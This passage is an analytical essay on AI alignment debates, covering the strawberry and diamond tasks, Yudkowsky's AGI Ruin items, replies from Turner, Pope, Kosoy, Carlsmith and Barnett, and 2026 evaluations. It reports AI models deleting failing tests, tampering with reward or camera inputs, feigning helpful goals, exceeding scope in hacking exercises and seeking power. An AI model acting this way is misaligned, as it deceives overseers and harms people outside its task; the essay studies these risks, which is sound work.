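Whether the plan works also depends on the wording of the task. It produces two new strawberries that match each other, which is enough for the 2018 version, but the 2023 version requires a copy of an existing strawberry, with all its bumps and bruises. To make that copy, another commenter proposed tiny machines that would burrow through the original, record its structure and print a duplicate. People would break the problem into parts and give narrow AI systems the difficult ones, such as predicting how proteins fold. The commenter thought that none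 of these systems would have to plan more than a month ahead.

If either scheme works, people could produce matching strawberries without any single AI that is both brilliant and obedient, and success would prove much less than Soares supposes. The task would also have to require that one system do most of the thinking or that the work be finished quickly. It currently has no deadline, though Yudkowsky's argument about pivotal acts gives him a reason to add one, since a hundred years of careful work would not stop a rival.

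### Strawberries and dogs

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objected to the choice of goal. In a comment on Soares's essay, he doubted that all goals are equally hard to give an AI. He thought it would be far harder to build an AGI that solves the strawberry problem than one that fills the future with dogs. Plenty of people care about dogs, so at least one known process produces intelligent minds with that concern. Nobody has met a person whose main purpose in life was to duplicate a strawberry, and Turner doubted that anyone could raise a child with that purpose, even with a deep understanding of human motivation.

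Quintin Pope, who like Turner studies how values form in people and AIs, extended this argument in a 2023 reply to Yudkowsky's podcast appearance. He argued that modern AI systems pick up a tendency roughly in proportion to how many examples of it are in their training data. That data contains almost no examples of people duplicating strawberries, but very many of people acting on human values and, by 2023, a good number of chatbots being helpful and honest. An alignment method could therefore work well for the goals that matter and badly for strawberries. Pope thought this might even be an advantage, since a method that worked equally well for every goal would also make it easy to build an AI obsessed with paperclips.

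To duplicate the strawberries, he would train an AI on broad aims, such as following instructions, doing science and not disrupting things, and then have it work on the task in many steps under human supervision. He said this would be general alignment applied to a strawberry and would not count as "strawberry alignment".

An AI that also wants other things could pass the test as Soares words it, because he asks only that people be able to get the AI to duplicate a strawberry. A good scientist could copy a strawberry because somebody asked, without caring about strawberries. So Turner and Pope have a strong case against trying to build a mind with a single tiny goal, but the test doesn't require one. Their actual disagreement with Soares is about whether broad, decent habits learned from human examples would survive in an AI much more capable than the people it learned from.

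### An AI that would not stand by

Turner's other objection is to the final instruction, which tells the AI to do nothing after it has made the strawberries. About 1.8 people die every second, or some 57 million over a year if the job took that long. An AI that cared about them would be reluctant to stop and do nothing, especially if it also expected some other AI to destroy the world. Turner concluded that a well-aligned AI might fail the test, so passing it could be harder than achieving the alignment people need to survive.

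This point seems right about Soares's wording. The AI that refuses to stand by is the kind that full value alignment is meant to produce, and it would fail the strawberry test because it is good. It would pass under Yudkowsky's milder wording, because making two strawberries and then going off to cure malaria would not destroy the world. A corrigible AI could pass either version, because it would stop when people told it to, even if it thought stopping was a mistake.

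Turner also found it hard to imagine how training could produce an AI that stops. He expects AIs to learn habits of thought that particular situations trigger. The habits that led an AI to breed one puppy would be triggered again afterwards and lead it to breed another, and the AI would notice that it had to stay switched on to do so. This is close to Yudkowsky's own worry, though Turner reaches it from a different theory of how minds learn. He agrees that "do nothing else" is very difficult but doubts that anyone needs to achieve it.

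### Learning what the user wants instead

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher associated with MIRI, thinks the narrow task is the wrong place to start. She argues that putting a strawberry on a plate sounds simpler than working out what somebody values because the phrase "without undesirable side effects" hides a great deal of complexity. She also thinks corrigibility is not a very natural property, and that people lack a clear idea of it even before they try to define it mathematically. By contrast, she thinks that what an agent is trying to achieve ought to have a fairly short mathematical definition. She would have the AI learn its user's preferences directly.

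The danger is that the AI would change the user into someone easier to please. Kosoy proposes that the AI consider only the past. It would treat the user as something like a program that was already running before anyone switched the AI on, and infer what that program was trying to do. Altering the user afterwards would gain the AI nothing, because the evidence would already be fixed.

Yudkowsky replied that this would be fine if humans had a definite set of goals and we knew what they were. As it is, builders would have to extract people's preferences about situations nobody has faced, using data collected while the AI was still weak enough to be safe. He thought this "much, much, much more difficult" than training an AI to be corrigible. Another defender of the narrow route was less sure which is easier in principle, but didn't believe anyone could get an AI to act on humanity's considered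 wishes within a year or two of the first AGI.

Kosoy's point about side effects is hard to dismiss, and the problem with the planets' orbits supports it, since an AI cannot tell a large impact from a small one without knowing something about what people care about. But it doesn't need to know everything they care about. To leave the world roughly alone, it has to recognise that a dead human matters more than a displaced pebble, though it doesn't have to know how people would want to spend the next million years.

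### The AI that only makes diamonds

MIRI has a companion problem that is even stranger as a product. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asked for a formula for an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it ran on an impossibly large computer. Unlike an agent doing the strawberry task, this one never has to stop. Yudkowsky chose diamond because what counts as diamond is physically clear. Soares defines it in a few words, as carbon atoms bound in a lattice of tetrahedra, whereas "strawberry" or "cellularly identical" would take much longer to define.

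For both reasons, Soares considers the diamond problem easier than the strawberry problem, but he says that people have "basically no idea" how to solve even the diamond problem. If somebody could reliably get a very capable AI to maximise diamond, he would call that an enormous advance, even though running the AI would kill everyone. The advance would be knowing how to keep a powerful AI pursuing a single goal that its builders chose.

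The commenter who wrote about strawberry-printing machines reversed Soares's ranking and called the diamond problem harder. Making strawberries takes little space and time, while turning the universe into diamond means tunnelling through every sort of material and defeating everyone who objects. That is a fair comparison of the engineering, but Soares is comparing how hard it is to give an AI each goal, not how much work the AI must then do to achieve it.

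Seen this way, the fact that nobody wants cellularly identical strawberries is not an objection to the task. A defender of MIRI's approach made this point about the diamond problem to an engineer, who had asked why anyone would tell an AI to maximise diamonds instead of asking it to plan a factory, order the equipment and supervise construction, one step at a time. The defender answered that a sensible developer would do just that, with the weakest AI that could manage each step. Solving the diamond problem would show that people had become less confused about how goal-directed minds work, and so were better able to design and limit the systems they did build.

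But a test of understanding can be harder than the job itself. Engineers built useful steam engines before anyone had a good theory of heat, and people might likewise get through the arrival of AGI without being able to pass the strawberry test. Another participant in the same discussion called the step-by-step approach "usable and robust tool construction" and thought it hardly counted as alignment, since it doesn't instil values in anything. The defender appealed to the reasoning behind the minimal bar, that weak tools would not stop somebody else from building a stronger system.

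## Is aiming an AI harder than giving it good values?

The minimal bar and the strawberry task both rest on the claim that aiming a powerful AI at any goal is much harder than choosing a good goal. Yudkowsky thinks that an AI company with a flawless description of what humanity wants would still have nearly all of its work ahead of it, because nobody knows how to make a powerful AI pursue that description or any other. In 2018 he estimated that aiming was at least 90% of the work. Soares likewise says that "the lion's share" of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all.

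Yudkowsky's paperclip example makes the same point. In his original version, nobody asks for paperclips. The builders have a sensible goal in mind but fail to give it to the AI, which ends up with a random goal that tiny paperclip-shaped molecules happen to satisfy best. People usually retell this as the story of a factory's AI that obediently turns the universe into paperclips, which loses the point. In the conversation that MIRI transcribed, Yudkowsky said that nobody at Google would be foolish enough to give an AI such an order.

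### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky starts from the only case he knows of in which optimisation produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured our ancestors only for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they and their relatives passed on. In item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, he points out that people don't pursue this fitness. They want things that used to lead to descendants, such as food and sex, and they invented contraception once they could.

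In item 15, Yudkowsky expects that a sharp gain in an AI's abilities will break many safety assumptions at once, after a long period in which they seemed sound. He compares this to human history. By his reckoning, farming arrived some 40,000 years into humanity's 50,000-year rise, and even farming did not immediately separate what people wanted from what spread their genes. The two separated later, when a great deal of technology came in one burst.

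Developers train a neural network by scoring its outputs and adjusting the numbers inside it so that the scores improve. This shapes what the network does, but in item 17 Yudkowsky says there is no general way to put a chosen goal inside it or to check that the goal is there. An AI that gives helpful answers might have the goal of helping, or it might have a different goal and give those answers to fool its developers.

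In item 19, Yudkowsky adds that the scores depend on what the AI senses or what reward it receives, and neither is the same as the state of the world. In the lessons with strawberries and a webcam, a photograph taped over the lens could produce the same picture as two real strawberries on a plate. A powerful AI that cared only about the picture, or about its reward, would do best to take control of the camera or the reward button and prevent anyone from taking it back.

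In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment, which he calls the central result. Training can correct an AI's false belief about chemistry because the belief leads to failed predictions, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in every training situation. There is also roughly one right answer to how the world works, whereas many different goals are equally consistent. He therefore expects an AI's competence to carry over to new situations, but not its good behaviour.

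Some of these items are less secure than others. Item 17 describes the tools of 2022, so better tools could make it outdated. The evolutionary argument relies on a single case, and item 21 matters only if an AI goes far beyond the situations in its training.

### Whether evolution is the right comparison

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution is a poor guide to AI training. Natural selection could change only the genome, which contains nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network directly, which they think is closer to how a brain learns. You can predict quite reliably that someone who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will think so too.

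A commenter on the essay replied that developers don't really have such fine control, because they change the network only through a simple score and a fixed update rule, both of which would easily fit into DNA. This answers the point about connections well, but it leaves out the training data, which developers also choose. The lending example depends on what the person learns from, not on anyone adjusting neurons.

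Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI company Anthropic, offers a stronger objection in his essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. Natural selection could not have made people care about genetic fitness itself, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model, however, learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing early in its training. Carlsmith grants that a model can understand honesty without caring about it, but he thinks learning the concept so early makes honesty more likely to become one of the model's goals.

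The review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* argues that humans went so far beyond the conditions they evolved in because they generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them. For example, mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics. The inventions that result also give people choices that nobody on the savannah had, such as contraception and video games. Pope has argued that humans pulled ahead because they pass on ideas in bulk, and that we shouldn't expect a similar leap from AI because language models already do this. The review objects that his account leaves out selecting ideas and building on them.

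It traces the dispute partly to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and ends up mostly pessimistic. The focus on supervision seems right, because the comparison with evolution is weak for a chatbot whose developers correct it every few weeks but much stronger for a group of AIs that do their own research for months and act on what they find.

### What language models changed

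The dispute over language models started earlier, when Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He said they had once considered it hard both to specify a function that could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an ordinary person can, and to get an AI to care about maximising it. He thought GPT-4 had brought such a function within reach, because people could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer.

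Barnett argued that GPT-4 would give its judgements openly, whereas an AI that merely understood people might lie or say nothing. He did not say that MIRI had expected AIs to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them. As he summarised the reply from Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger, the argument had always been about getting an AI to care. Pointing an AI in a chosen direction was something like 99% of the problem, and finding the right values was the rest.

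The strawberry example supports their account of when they began saying this. Five years before GPT-4, Yudkowsky had already attributed at least 90% of the work to a task with no moral depth, so he did not invent the distinction to explain away chatbots. But the record also supports Barnett. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the flooded workshop from *Fantasia* to explain the danger, and the first difficulty he named was that the broom's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. A year earlier, he had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

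The strawberry task itself contains some of this difficulty. "Do nothing else" is hard to write down partly because somebody has to say which side effects matter, and a language model can now do that fairly well. So part of Yudkowsky's 90% was specification, which has become easier. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky replied "Well said" to someone else's remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

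A model's judgement may still not be good enough for an AI to maximise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model is badly wrong about one plan in a million. Someone who asked it about a thousand plans would have only a 0.1% chance of encountering a mistake. An AI that searched a billion plans for the highest score would encounter about a thousand mistakes, and if the model rated even one terrible plan above all the good ones, the AI would choose it. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human judgement, and says Yudkowsky's early essays did not demand it. That is fair if the AI only consults the model before acting, but not if it searches for the plan the model scores highest.

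### Passing the tests or fixing the code

In April 2026 a LessWrong writer went through Yudkowsky's 2022 list item by item. The writer still agreed with most of it, but thought that four years of progress had fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. The main complaint was that Yudkowsky's arguments rely heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution", and he never says where the danger begins. The writer argued that methods only have to work from each model to the next, not all the way from GPT-3 to a model from 2026.

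On item 19, the writer joked that somebody could watch an AI surround the Sun with solar collectors and still ask whether it was only optimising its sensory data. Commenters objected that an AI which cared only about its inputs would probably tamper with them instead, and the writer conceded that the passage attacked a straw man. One commenter then defended item 19, saying that no known technique reliably gives a language model preferences about the world rather than about the signals it receives.

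Another commenter answered with an example from programming. When their code failed its tests, earlier models sometimes deleted the tests so that the run would pass. Newer models do this less often, which suggests that developers can move a model's preferences towards what they want. The defender then relied on two more modest claims, that nobody knows what today's models want and that nobody can reliably choose it. The commenter accepted both, but pointed out that they belong to other items on the list and do not show that goals about the world are especially hard to instil.

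The programming example weakens item 19, at least in its strong form. But a model might also stop deleting tests because it has learned that people check for deleted tests. To tell the difference, researchers would need to see what it does when it predicts no chance of being caught, or read its goals directly, which they can't do, according to item 17.

### How human-like a safe AI has to be

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave an AI with a tangle of strange drives that only partly overlap with being helpful. Carlsmith thinks that is quite likely, and he accepts that if an AI pursued slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as possible, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But he denies that anyone needs to build such an AI. He would rather have one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and he thinks it could be safe even if its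 drives were fairly alien. Image-recognition systems make mistakes that no human would make, yet people still find them reliable enough to use.

The refusal has to apply to the AI's own actions, not to results in the world. An AI that wanted as little lying as possible might tell one lie to prevent five. Carlsmith wants one that won't lie now, even if its honesty means it will tell five lies later. He also uses this distinction to answer Yudkowsky's argument from consistency, in which someone with circular preferences pays for taxi rides forever. The honest AI has no circular preferences at any one moment, although its priorities change over time. Carlsmith also doubts that the disadvantages of such inconsistency would be large enough to remove it.

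He admits that an AI may find ways around prohibitions. An AI that will not lie may look for a way to gain power without lying, and the more routes to power it has, the less any one prohibition helps. He therefore places his hope in AIs of intermediate ability, which have few routes to power, strong inhibitions and something to lose if they fail. He wants these AIs to help make the next ones safe. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power.

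Carlsmith's approach still requires aiming, since someone has to get the AI to refuse and to keep refusing, but it offers a larger target. Yudkowsky already preferred corrigibility to full value alignment and still expected it to fail, so the two disagree mostly about how well the refusals would hold up under pressure from a capable mind.

### What good behaviour can prove

Barnett and colleagues also say that the case for doom is unfalsifiable. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations that were not in its training data, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train their models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a colleague's home-made cookies would be weak evidence of friendliness, because they might be part of a plan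 to poison the office. They add that the misbehaviour Yudkowsky and Soares cite, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, is familiar from humans and so does not support a theory of alien drives.

One commenter replied that the relevant behaviour may not appear until a system is very capable, and that a logical argument can still give people reason to worry. Another pointed out that an AI's drives don't have to be alien to be dangerous, because a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would also be frightening.

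Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes the charge more precise. Let *F* be the theory that a model's good behaviour will fail once it could seize power, and *L* the theory that it will last. After an observation *E*, the odds between them become

$$\frac{P(F\mid E)}{P(L\mid E)}=\frac{P(F)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid F)}{P(E\mid L)}$$

Suppose that *F* predicts good behaviour in 95% of tests on today's models and *L* predicts it in 99%. One good result multiplies the odds on *F* by 0.96, and one bad result multiplies them by 5, so it takes about 39 good results to cancel a bad one. It can therefore be reasonable to give more weight to the bad cases. But if both theories predict the same behaviour from today's models, neither kind of result changes the odds. Carlsmith makes the same complaint without the formula when he says that people who learn from the bad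 cases should also learn from the good ones. Yudkowsky and Soares present the misbehaviour as what their theory predicts, so they should give the good behaviour some weight too. It is hard to say how much, because conversations with the same model are not fully independent tests.

### The evidence of 2026

According to the spring reassessment, the classic failures of corrigibility, such as resisting new instructions, were not appearing in practice. Later evidence was less clear-cut. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve one protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the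 intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

That is about one run in five. The exercise resembles a small strawberry task, because the model had a narrow goal and was supposed to leave everything else alone. But it wasn't designed to study goals, and we can't tell from the count alone whether the model misunderstood the limits or ignored them.

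Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The instructions said the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, so these cases are weaker evidence of bad goals. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. Staff found the fourth in August, in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

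If none of those 481 million transcripts contains a catastrophe, and if they count as independent trials, the chance of a catastrophe in any one transcript is very probably below about six in a billion. That bound holds only for situations like the ones in the transcripts. In item 14 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI may not seriously consider replacing its makers until it expects to succeed, and none of these models was in that position. Good behaviour today is evidence that developers can get models to act decently across a vast range of ordinary work, which counts against the gloomier readings of items 17 and 19. It is much weaker evidence of how an AI would behave if it could kill everyone and knew it.

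Anthropic has to make this kind of inference about its own models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which is close to Yudkowsky's worry in item 15.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly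 light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

By the minimal bar, being too weak to do much damage is the wrong reason for a model to be safe, because such a model's record gives nobody "justifiable cause to believe" that a stronger one will spare them. The weakness also may not last long. Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more access to Anthropic's data, again judged the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.
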